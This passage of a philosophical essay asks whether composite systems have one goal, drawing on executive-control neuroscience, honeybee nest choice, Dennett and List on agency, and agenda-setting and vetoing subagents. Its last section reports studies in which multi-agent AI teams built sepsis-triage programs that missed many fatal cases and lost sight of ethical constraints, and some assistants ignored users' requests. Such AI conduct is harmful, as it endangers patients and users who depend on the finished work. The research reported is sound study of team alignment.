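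Their own account divides action into detecting a signal, selecting an action and carrying it out. Evidence builds up to a threshold, much as in the drift-diffusion model, but with a separate total for each possible action. They illustrate this with someone who could eat either a carrot or some crisps. Suppose the threshold is 20, and evidence builds up by 5 every tenth of a second for the carrot and by 4 for the crisps. If she notices both at once, the carrot reaches the threshold first, after 0.4 seconds. If she notices the carrot 0.2 seconds after the crisps, the crisps reach it first, at 0.5 seconds compared with 0.6 for the carrot. The only thing that went wrong in the second case is that she noticed the carrot too late, though an observer might say that her self-control had failed.

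This is much better than a box labelled "self-control", because it predicts that moving the carrot to the front of the shelf will help. But it doesn't explain why evidence for the carrot builds up faster. Verbruggen and colleagues say that rules held in memory influence the process, and that the system adjusts itself when the outcome is poor. A diet could be such a rule. But "poor" depends on a standard, and someone who wants to lose weight will use a different standard from someone who wants to enjoy the evening.

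In *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control*, André Vandierendonck proposes a different replacement for the executive. His system has a memory that holds the current task, a collection of learned rules, and an engine that applies the strongest rule that matches what is in memory. Suppose a student is revising and her phone buzzes. One rule, with a strength of 5, is to look at the phone when it buzzes. Another, with a strength of 6, is to ignore it when the current task is revision. Both match, so the engine applies the second. If the task were no longer in her memory, only the first would match, and she would look at the phone.

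The engine doesn't need a rule for applying rules, so it avoids Ryle's regress as Fodor's computer did. It also works without evaluating phones or exams. As with the seven comparators, though, the good sense must already be in the strengths of the rules and the choice of task. The word "distributed" in the title is a little surprising. Vandierendonck divides the executive's duties among three components, but every rule still has to pass through one of them, the engine, which settles the conflicts.

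### How a swarm chooses a nest

Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden, in *Control without controllers*, question the search for a control module of any kind. They suggest that the same large population of simple units might both carry out processes and control them, with control emerging from the rules by which the units affect one another. We can distinguish control from the processes under control, but the brain need not keep them in separate places. The researchers explain this unfamiliar kind of system by comparing the brain to social animals and to insects that live in groups.

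Honeybees give the clearest example. When a colony divides, a swarm of several thousand bees hangs from a branch while scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a good hole returns and performs a waggle dance that indicates the hole's location, and other scouts go to inspect it. The swarm has one queen and can't split up, so it faces the same problem as a creature with one body. Most scouts visit only one site, so hardly any bee can compare sites.

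Thomas Seeley and colleagues studied how the contest ends in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012). They took swarms to an island off Maine with few natural nest sites and set out two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts with a different colour of paint at each box and filmed the dances on the swarm. Sometimes another bee interrupted a dancer by head-butting her and giving a short beep, and a dancer that received enough of these stop signals gave up dancing. The paint showed that the signals came mostly from scouts that had visited the other box.

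The two groups of scouts were therefore suppressing each other, much as hunger and thirst do in Minsky's cross-exclusion. Seeley and colleagues modelled the process mathematically. In their model, if scouts never sent stop signals, or sent them to all dancers alike, the swarm could deadlock between two equally good sites. If scouts sent enough of them to dancers for the other site, one site won. Once a real swarm had chosen and was getting ready to fly, the scouts sent stop signals to the dancers for both boxes, which probably helped to end the dancing.

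The experiment shows that a group can settle a conflict without any member that compares the options and chooses between them. It's weaker evidence about minds with conflicting aims, because the scouts disagree only about where to live. They all do best if the swarm finds a good home, so a scout loses very little when the swarm chooses a different box. But when an animal is both hungry and tired, choosing rest leaves its hunger unsatisfied. The comparison can also show only that brains could work like swarms.

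*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes a map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Many networks in the map strongly influence the neurons that drive the fly's muscles and other organs, which suggests that no single network controls its behaviour. Two structures with notably little direct influence seem to supervise other circuits, but only for some behaviours, and damage to them has limited and specific effects. The fly may therefore have several arbiters with narrow powers, like the part that shuts down feeding when an animal is afraid.

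### The case for a central selector

The basal ganglia are the best candidate for a place where actions compete. Hazy and colleagues model memory gating with a version of a circuit that many researchers think selects movements. The circuit constantly inhibits almost everything the animal might do, and it selects an action by lifting the inhibition on that action only. *Human subthalamic nucleus activity during non-motor decision making* extends the idea to decisions that involve no movement, such as whether to remember someone's name.

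In 1999 the neuroscientists Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney argued that evolution might favour a central selector because it saves wiring. If each of eight drives has to inhibit each of the others directly, the creature needs 56 connections, and a ninth drive would need 16 more. If every drive sends one line to a selector and gets one line back, eight drives need only 16 connections, and a ninth adds two. Brains use a lot of energy, so saving wiring is a real advantage, but that doesn't establish that brains evolved a central selector.

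The basal ganglia are also less centralised than they look on a diagram. Hazy and colleagues estimate that the human prefrontal cortex may have as many as 20,000 patches that can be updated separately, each with its own loop through the basal ganglia. What is drawn as one gate may therefore be thousands of small gates side by side. Competition between them could still produce a single winner without any neuron monitoring them all.

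A second candidate is the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes and elsewhere that become more active in almost any difficult task. Badre, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, describes an experiment that tested for this network by comparing hard and easy versions of many tasks, some verbal and some spatial. The hard versions activated the same regions each time. John Duncan, who leads this line of research, thinks the network breaks a complex problem into small steps and moves attention from one step to the next.

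Badre doubts that the brain's control network is a single controller. He argues that the idea that all control comes from one system is a "zombie hypothesis", hard to get rid of because any experiment that fails to find a difference between two kinds of control seems to support it, even if the experiment was just too imprecise to detect one. There is also good evidence that the network is really two networks. Even when people are resting, activity rises and falls together within each of two sets of regions, and brain damage in one set weakens the connections within that set but not within the other. It is much less clear how the two networks' functions differ. Some researchers think that one adjusts control from moment to moment while the other maintains the current task, but no experiment has cleanly separated these functions.

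In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026) asked whether monkeys have the network too. People and two macaques solved mazes on a screen by moving their eyes from one point to the next. At each step, two of the neighbouring points were open, and they had to choose the one that brought them closer to a goal they had seen earlier. In the control task there was no goal and only one point was open, so they made similar eye movements without choosing.

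In people, the maze activated all nine patches of the usual network and some neighbouring regions. In the macaques, it activated roughly corresponding areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in the parietal lobes and in a few other places. But on the outer side of the frontal lobes, where people have several separate patches, the macaques had one large one. Part of the basal ganglia was active in both species. The journal's editors judged the evidence incomplete, since the two species did somewhat different versions of the task (the monkeys' mazes never took more than two steps) and the researchers processed each species' data differently. The evidence is also limited because it comes from only two monkeys and one task.

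If the result holds up, a widespread network for difficult tasks is probably older than our species. But activity that rises with difficulty shows only that a region is involved, not that it is in charge, because the regions that carry out the work would become more active along with any region that supervised them.

### The dispute today

Zhou, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, review the field and conclude that the homunculus is still a problem. They say that no modern theory openly includes one, but many models need something that behaves like one. A common type of model treats control as the result of the brain weighing the benefits of effort against its costs, much as an economist would. Such a model may not explain how neurons represent the benefits and costs or where their values come from. Zhou and colleagues add that models of the prefrontal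 cortex tend to depend on signals from a source that already contains the relevant information about goals and rules.

Zhou and colleagues set out several views about where control comes from. At one extreme, a few specialised regions control the rest of the brain. In intermediate views, control passes down through a hierarchy, or regions combine simpler representations to suit the task. At the other extreme is a heterarchy, like Minsky's See and Move, in which groups of regions form and dissolve as the task requires and signals run in every direction. The striatum, part of the basal ganglia, sends signals back up to the cortex, which makes a strict hierarchy harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues don't think researchers have to choose one view, since a heterarchy could temporarily organise itself into a hierarchy. They also point out that the region that seems to lead a loop depends partly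 on where the scientist starts describing it.

They propose using network control theory, a branch of mathematics that engineers developed for steering complicated systems. It treats the brain as a set of regions with connections of known strength, and calculates how activity spreads. Suppose region X has an activity of 4, region Y has an activity of 1, and the connection from X to Y has a strength of 0.5. Ignoring any decay, Y will be at 3 on the next step, because it receives 4 × 0.5 from X. If we want Y to reach 5 instead, we could add 2 to Y directly or add 4 to X one step earlier. Using X takes a larger push if we want to change only Y, but it may take a smaller total push if X also feeds ten other regions that we want to change. In this theory, a good controller is a region from which a small push can move the whole brain into many different states.

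This defines "controller" precisely without a homunculus, and it makes control a matter of degree. Every region controls the others to some extent, and researchers can calculate how much. But they must first choose a target pattern of activity. The calculation can show that pushing X is a way to reach that pattern with little effort, but it can't explain why the brain would push X or aim for that pattern rather than another. Badre also asks whether being able to steer the brain from one state to another is the same as controlling thought and action. A region could be very well placed to steer the brain's activity and still play no part in resolving conflicts between hunger and rest.

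### What anatomy can't decide

Whether control is located in one place or spread across the brain does not settle whether there is a homunculus. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that every conflict between an animal's drives ends in the same cubic millimetre of tissue. That tissue might contain nothing more than the seven comparators. It would then be a central arbiter in the fullest sense, but there would be no regress, because it would have no intelligence to explain.

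Suppose instead that the conflicts end through activity across nine patches of cortex, none of which is essential. Together, the patches might still receive input from every drive, track how long each has gone without control of the body, and give control to the one that has gone longest. They would then be an arbiter, just as a single component doing the same job would be. If the patches also planned ahead and understood what the animal needed, we would still have to explain their combined intelligence. Calling the process "distributed" removes a homunculus only if someone can say what the simple units do and how their interaction produces the result, as Seeley and colleagues did for the bees.

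A better way to look for an arbiter is to interfere with the system, as the engineer did when she replaced the comparators and left the drives alone. If researchers could change how an animal's conflicts turn out without altering its drives or their effects on one another, they would have good reason to say that something else was settling those conflicts, wherever it was. Brain scans of people doing hard tasks can't show this, and most experiments on executive control weren't designed to. They give people one task at a time and tell them what to aim for, so they study conflict between an instruction and a habit, whereas the creature's conflict was between two things it wanted, and nobody told it which mattered more.

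## Whether the arbiter's goal is the goal of the whole

Suppose researchers interfered with the eight-drive creature in this way and found an arbiter whose goal is for the creature to live a long time. They might conclude that the creature's goal is a long life. That would conflate three claims: that a part of the creature has this goal, that the whole creature behaves as if it had this goal, and that the creature has the goal because the part does.

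An arbiter may want a long life but always lose to curiosity, as Leontius's reason lost to his appetite, so that the creature tastes every strange berry it finds. Or the creature may behave as if it wanted a long life when no part of it wants one. Its drives make it eat, sleep and hide from wolves, which keeps it alive for years, though none of them is directed at anything beyond the same afternoon. Or the arbiter may want a long life and the creature may have one, but only because of its drives, since the arbiter's signals never reach the legs.

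Ending the regress doesn't establish any of the three claims. It shows only that an arbiter wouldn't need another arbiter inside it. The seven comparators end the regress, but a creature that has them may still walk back and forth between food and water without seeming to pursue anything for long. Cross-exclusion also ends the regress, but it involves no arbiter whose goal could become the creature's. An arbiter with one simple aim ends the regress too, even if the drives override that arbiter every day.

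### A goal as a pattern in behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance is the most direct way to ascribe a goal to a whole. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described how we can predict what a thing will do by assuming that it is rational. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, then expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that anything counts as an intentional system if this method usefully predicts its behavior, and that we needn't ask whether it "really" has beliefs and wants.

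The test can seem too generous, because we can also predict a thermostat by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition", under which we may speak of wants only when doing so unifies episodes of behavior that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat does the same thing whenever the room is cold, and we can predict that just by describing its switch. A hungry creature might open a cupboard, dig up a carrot or follow someone carrying a sandwich, and it's hard to say what these have in common without mentioning food.

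In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked when a pattern is real. He printed six pictures, each with 900 dots in alternating blocks of black and white, with different amounts of random noise added. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For a fairly clean picture, the description "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88..." is much shorter. In the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions uses all the bits that the rule saves. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

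We could apply this to a hundred afternoons on which the creature went to the kitchen, the bed or the window. A plain list of where it went takes about 158 bits. If it went to the kitchen on ninety of those afternoons, we could say "the kitchen" and specify the ten exceptions, which takes about 54 bits. The pattern is real, but a stone that always rolls into the same hollow also shows a real pattern. "It wants food" has to do better than "it goes to the kitchen", for example by predicting that the creature will go to the garden if someone moves the bread there.

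On this view, nothing inside the creature has to hold the goal, because the pattern is in what the whole creature does. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells to work as a chess computer, even though the rule has nothing to do with chess. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the state of every cell, or could take the much quicker but riskier route of asking what a good player would do.

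Dennett accepts an awkward consequence of this view. Two observers might explain the same person, Ella, by different sets of beliefs and desires. Both predict her well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself, and each dismisses their own failed predictions as noise. He thinks there could be two equally real patterns in her behavior, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Similarly, one observer might say that the creature wants food and is sometimes lazy, and another that it wants comfort and finds eating comfortable. If both predicted its behavior equally well, it would be wrong to speak of *the* goal of the creature.

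### Goals that something inside has to hold

According to Dennett, Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as structures in the brain. Dennett calls this "industrial-strength Realism". On this view, the noise in behaviour comes from slips and interruptions that partly hide an orderly inner process.

Dennett replies that the order could come from many small events, none of which follows the rule we see. He made another set of pictures by scattering black dots most densely around five positions, which produced five blurry bands. A program then repeatedly picked a narrow vertical strip at random and changed all the dots in it to whichever colour was more common there. After enough repetitions, the bands had sharp edges, much like those in the first pictures, although the program contained no instruction to draw an edge.

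The philosopher Christian List (2021) takes a position between these two. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he says that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. If we can successfully interpret something as an agent, that is good evidence that it meets these conditions, but it isn't what makes it an agent. Unlike Fodor, he doesn't require the states to be in a brain, so a company could have them in the way its members are organised.

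These views disagree less often than we might expect. Suppose someone leaves out a delicious syrup that will kill the creature in five years. A creature that wanted a long life would refuse the syrup if it knew this, but one with only its eight drives would drink it, because none of them responds to harm that far off. Predicting the creature's behavior from a desire for a long life would then fail, so Dennett can also say that it never had that goal. The views differ only if such predictions succeed in every situation we try and we still find nothing inside the creature that represents a long life. Dennett would say that the creature has the goal, while List would have to say that we had drawn a false conclusion from its behavior.

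Dennett holds that even a mere pattern can be a cause. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. So we can show that people's beliefs make a difference by varying them. The argument is good, but it concerns the beliefs of whole people. To find out whether the creature has its goal *because* the arbiter does, we would have to vary the arbiter's goal and leave everything else alone.

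The stricter views don't settle that question either. The arbiter might contain a perfectly explicit representation of a long life that has no influence on the legs. (If Bennett and Hacker are right that only whole persons want things, we can say that the arbiter steers towards a long life, and the same question arises.)

### A goal that no member has

A whole can also have a goal that none of its parts has. List argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right, since social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them. The pedestrians on a street aren't such an agent, because ascribing a goal to them as a group explains nothing. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, provided that its goal is still needed to explain what it does.

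List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, show why the goals of such a group can differ from those of its members. They argue that a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't in general be a function of its members' judgements on that same proposition. Suppose three partners agree that their company should open a shop if there is enough demand, the rent is affordable and they can find staff, but each doubts a different one of these conditions.

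| | Enough demand? | Affordable rent? | Available staff? | Open a shop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Partner 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Partner 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the company went by the majority in every column, it would accept all three conditions and reject what follows from them. To stay consistent, it can vote on the conditions and draw the conclusion from the results. It will then set out to open a shop that no partner wants. If all three partners had doubted every condition, they would still have voted "no" in the last column, but the company wouldn't have opened a shop. So nobody could work out the company's goal just from what the partners think about the shop.

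The company now has a goal, in the sense that it signs a lease and advertises for staff. None of its parts has that goal, so the company can't have it because one of them does. Critics of group agency object that the members may vote strategically. If partner 2 foresees the result, she can pretend to doubt the demand as well, and the shop never opens. We could explain that outcome only by looking at what partner 2 wanted, so treating the company as a single agent would hide the cause. I think this shows that explaining an outcome by a group's goal can be wrong, but not that it always is.

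### An arbiter that never votes

An arbiter can also give the whole its apparent goal without taking sides in any vote. Suppose that the creature can go to the kitchen (x), the bed (y) or the window to investigate a noise (z), and that three of its drives rank these as follows:

- Hunger: x, then y, then z.
- Rest: y, then z, then x.
- Curiosity: z, then x, then y.

Hunger and curiosity prefer option x to y, hunger and rest prefer y to z, and rest and curiosity prefer z to x. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and whatever the creature does, two of the three drives prefer another option. Suppose an arbiter decides only which two options the drives vote on first. The winner then faces the remaining option.

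| Order of votes | Result if each drive votes for the option it prefers | Result if the drives look ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y against z, then the winner against x | x | z |
| z against x, then the winner against y | y | x |
| x against y, then the winner against z | z | y |

If the drives vote for what they prefer, an arbiter that wants the kitchen to win can put the bed against the window first. The bed wins that vote and then loses to the kitchen. If the drives look ahead, the same order produces the window. The bed would lose to the kitchen in the second vote but the window would beat it, so the first vote is really a choice between the kitchen and the window, and two of the drives prefer the window. The arbiter can still get any result it wants by choosing a different order.

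Someone who watched this creature go to the kitchen every afternoon for a month could predict its behavior very well by assuming that it wants food. They would probably attribute the behavior to hunger, since x is hunger's first choice. But if we changed only the arbiter's goal, from x to y, the creature would start going to bed, even though its hunger was unchanged. We need this kind of evidence to say that the arbiter's goal explains the creature's behavior.

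The arbiter has this power only because the drives' majority preferences form a cycle. If curiosity ranked the options z, y, x, then bed would beat both the kitchen and the window, and the creature would go to bed whatever order the arbiter chose. The arbiter would still want the kitchen and be just as good at arranging votes, but its goal would make no difference to what the creature did.

With more options, a fixed order of votes gives the arbiter less power over drives that look ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that the arbiter can regain this power by choosing each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. In the paper's example, an agenda setter ranks four options A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Three voters rank them D, A, B, C; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B. The group starts with D, and in each of three rounds the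 setter proposes a replacement, which passes if a majority accept it.

All three voters prefer D to A, yet they end up with A. The setter proposes C, then B, then A. In the first round, the voters know that accepting C will lead to A. But if they reject it, the setter will still have two rounds, enough to move them from D to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, so they accept C. They would all be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept D, but they can't rely on one another to do so, because in the last round two of them would take C over D.

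Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite option if and only if the situation is what they call manipulable, meaning that for every option except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. If the creature's arbiter made its proposals in this way, its second choice would matter too. An arbiter that ranks the kitchen first, bed second and the window third could always get the creature to the kitchen. One that ranks the kitchen first, the window second and bed third could not if the creature started at the window, because the only option that a majority prefers to the window is bed, which the arbiter likes even less. "It wants to go to the kitchen" would then be true of the arbiter, but would wrongly predict that the creature goes there.

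Whether a group that ends up with A really wants A depends on which view of goals we accept. For Dennett, it is enough that ascribing the goal would predict the group's choices. Someone who thinks a whole has a goal only if its parts in some way share or accept it will say that only the setter got her way. They can still agree about what happened and what caused it.

### Parts with vetoes

A composite without such an arbiter may not have a definite goal. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

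The committee leaves the two toppings unranked and keeps whichever it has. It isn't indifferent, since an indifferent committee would be willing to swap back and forth, and it has no hidden preference for one of the toppings. It therefore has no utility function, meaning that no set of scores for the options would have the committee always choosing the higher one. But nobody can exploit it by charging for a series of swaps that ends where it began, because it never accepts a swap that either member dislikes.

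Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't go in a circle, if the number of options is finite. Each option gets one score per member, and the committee accepts a swap only if no member's score falls. With two members, plain pizza could be (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). He took this as a theoretical reason to think that people have competing parts. It's a weak reason, because it shows only that a committee could have made the same choices, and a single agent with gaps in its preferences could have made them too.

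If a creature's hunger, need for rest and curiosity could each veto a move between the kitchen, the bed and the window, the creature would stay wherever it was, because every move would leave at least one drive less satisfied. An observer would think it wanted food if it was in the kitchen and rest if it was in bed, but it would be there only because it had started there.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew part of the argument. Suppose John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They share a pizza, and someone occasionally offers to swap it for another. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. So they can miss out on pepperoni, which both of them prefer to mushroom.

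They could do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with another. They choose the probabilities so that, on average, they have anchovy as often as before but sometimes have pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If both give up these vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single agent might. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that parts with vetoes have an incentive to turn themselves into something with one utility function.

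The conclusion needs more than the fact that nobody can exploit the pair. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* states that we must also assume the system won't pass up certain gains. John and David must also expect roughly the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit them both. They have to look ahead when they sign the contract, even though in the example they judge each later offer only by the pizza in front of them. And something has to keep David to the deal when he has anchovy, his favourite of the three, and somebody offers pepperoni.

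The argument also doesn't apply to the creature. John and David can gain because they both want to swap mushroom for pepperoni, but no swap among x, y and z suits all three drives. By the definitions in *Why Not Subagents?*, the creature already counts as having a utility function. But that function gives the kitchen, the bed and the window the same score, so the creature has a goal only in a very thin sense.

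### Adding up what the parts want

A weighted sum gives the whole a utility function more directly. If each drive gives its first choice 2 points, its second 1 and its last 0, then x, y and z get 3 points each. If hunger's points count for 10 per cent more, the totals are 3.2, 3.1 and 3, and the creature goes to the kitchen. It now has a complete ranking without an arbiter, though the weights affect the outcome much as the arbiter did by choosing the order of votes.

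The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for such sums. He considered agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they score each possible outcome, weight the scores by probability and choose the action with the highest total. He proved that, under assumptions that look reasonable, a group of these agents can act as another such agent only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

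In March 2025, Ngo objected with an example. Alice and Bob each value every additional cake as much as the last. Suppose there are 13 cakes, and the merged agent gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4. If Alice gets *a* cakes, the weighted total is 0.6*a* + 0.4(13 − *a*), or 5.2 + 0.2*a*, which is highest when she gets all 13. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets them all. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same total, and the slightest inducement could make the merged agent give all the cakes to one person.

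Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the larger weight. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two, so the merged agent couldn't value the toss for its fairness. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the deal. Ngo concluded that an agent maximising a sum of their utilities has no way to respect Alice's and Bob's interests separately.

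Several commenters replied that ideal bargainers would still accept a sum. Alice and Bob should want a deal that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off, and every such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If they can't agree on a sum, they can toss a coin once, before they merge, to decide which one the new agent will maximise. The trouble with the cakes also comes from an unusual assumption. If enjoyment rose with the square root of the number of cakes, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give Alice nine cakes and Bob four.

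Another commenter defended using the sum even when Alice and Bob value every cake equally. Suppose the available flour makes 12 cakes of the kind Alice likes or 10 of the kind Bob likes on half of all days, and the reverse on the other days. If they split the flour equally every day, each gets an average of 5.5 cakes a day. If all the flour goes to whoever can get more cakes from it, each gets an average of 6. Maximizing an equally weighted sum produces the second allocation, and someone who cared only about the number of cakes should be glad to accept it.

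Ngo agreed that this describes ideal bargaining, but answered that it breaks down as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob can't read each other's utilities, so each has to rely on what the other reports. If Alice says she enjoys every cake twice as much as she really does, the sum will favour her by 24 to 10 on her good days and by 20 to 12 on Bob's, and she will get all the flour. One commenter suggested they build the merged agent together, with each checking what went into it. Ngo replied that this would help only if their goals were written out where both could read them, and that Alice might even change herself to care more about cake before the inspection.

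The commenters seem right about what Alice and Bob would agree to if each knew what the other wanted and could count on the deal. Ngo questions whether real parts could ever be in that position. He prefers procedures that leave each party some control, such as letting Alice cut a cake and Bob choose a piece. Neither has to trust the other, since Alice can secure half by cutting evenly and Bob can take whichever piece he likes better. But as Ngo points out, such a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own, even if its participants do. So although Alice and Bob could act together fairly, we couldn't predict what they would do by asking what the pair wants.

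## What this means for saying that a composite AI system has one goal

The same difficulty arises with AI systems. An AI agent is a program that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out tasks. Most agents run on a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. Engineers now use teams of agents, often with one in charge, and it's natural to say that a team "wants" to finish software or cut costs. People also say that a single language model wants things, although the same model can answer as a polite assistant or as a villain.

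Someone who says "this system wants X" may mean only that treating it as wanting X predicts its behavior, which is enough for Dennett's intentional stance. Or she may mean that something inside the system holds the goal and uses it to guide what the system does. A team of agents is the easier case to examine because researchers can see and change every part.

### A team without conflicting aims

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so each had to sacrifice some safety or some savings. Of the 100 patients in the final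 test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Catching the required 27 cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

Sometimes one agent did the whole job. Otherwise a manager split it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, and the coders couldn't message one another. All nine agents ran on the same language model and knew both targets, and their aims didn't conflict.

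The researchers repeated this with five models from the AI company Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the team's program caught cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. So the same nine-agent team could behave almost like one agent or very differently, depending on which model the agents used.

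The members' aims were a poor guide to what the team would do, and so was the team's record on another task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a similar problem across 12 software and consulting tasks. Agents working on narrow sub-problems lost sight of ethical constraints on the whole job.

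Having a coordinator didn't help the sepsis team, even though the coordinator read the full task, including the 95% target, before dividing it up. If a coordinator's goal automatically became the team's goal, the team should have put about as much weight on safety as a single agent did.

To find out what went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The Mythos Preview team did each of these less often than the single agent. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across the five models from 24 points to 4. The researchers call the problem diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency when others are present. The adjustment is statistical,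 so some other difference between the runs could explain part of the drop. For the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

"The team wants to finish its modules" would probably have predicted the Mythos Preview team better than "the team wants to catch sepsis".

### Whether a safety lead is an arbiter

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to fix the teams. Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. They had more success making one of the eight coders a safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, though the results were uneven for two of the models. The most reliable fix, which raised the share by 32 points, combined a lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing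 up the work.

The safety lead doesn't look much like an arbiter, because the coders weren't in conflict. About three quarters of the lead's benefit disappeared when the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, which suggests that the lead mostly did work that nobody else was doing.

But the lead could also overrule the others by rewriting their files, which is an arbiter's power. Giving one agent this power seems to matter, because telling every coder to fix any safety problem anywhere in the program didn't close the gap. There was also a conflict to settle between safety and cost, although every member faced it and no two were on opposite sides.

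We could separate the two roles by telling the lead to protect the budget instead of the patients. If the finished program then treated fewer people, the lead's aim would explain how the team had traded safety against cost, and the lead would be an arbiter with its own aims. If the program stayed much the same, the team had probably just needed someone to test the program.

### Agents that work for different people

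Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied teams with real conflicts, because each agent serves a different person. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator that served everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value with the model Opus 5, while a team with one agent per researcher achieved 30%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

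The researchers then added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change the agents' jobs, and in others it gave advice that the researchers told the agents to follow. Both kinds of lead improved the results at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator. This lead is an arbiter in the full sense, since it decides between agents with different goals.

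In another setting, four agents each try to get a software change approved before a deadline, but they share testing machines that can't check every change in time. In the hardest scenario, which had only one machine, an Opus 5 team completed 65% of the value of the best plan. Adding a lead without guidance reduced this to 38%. When the team had no lead but every agent was told the release manager's order of priority, it reached 97%. That result comes from only five runs, but the difference is large.

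The team without a lead behaved as if it had one goal, to get the most valuable changes through, even though each agent still worked for a different person. The order of priority came from outside the team and did most of what the arbiter was supposed to do. It resembles the common scale for the eight drives' bids.

A coordinator helps only if the lack of one caused the problem. In a third setting, personal assistants put together a shared order or booking, and one user makes a special request, such as having only a side dish. Often an agent checked out before reading the message about the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts and let only a lead agent check out. The team honoured the request in 47% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%.

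Knowing exactly how often the members choose each option may not be enough to predict the team's results. Suppose two pairs of agents can each use service A or service B, and each service has room for one agent from each pair. If both agents in the first pair choose A and both in the second choose B, two agents fail. If each pair splits between A and B, nobody fails, yet two agents choose each service in both cases. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a real case with groups of nine. The researchers handed out the same set of numbers in two ways, giving all nine agents in a group either the same number or different ones. In two of the models they tested, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate both ways, but the groups' results differed markedly.

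A lead agent can explain why one particular team acts as one, but not unity in general. The safety lead runs on the same model as the agents it supervises, so it has all their abilities and is a homunculus in the original sense. We still have to ask what makes a single model act as one.

### How well one ranking fits a language model

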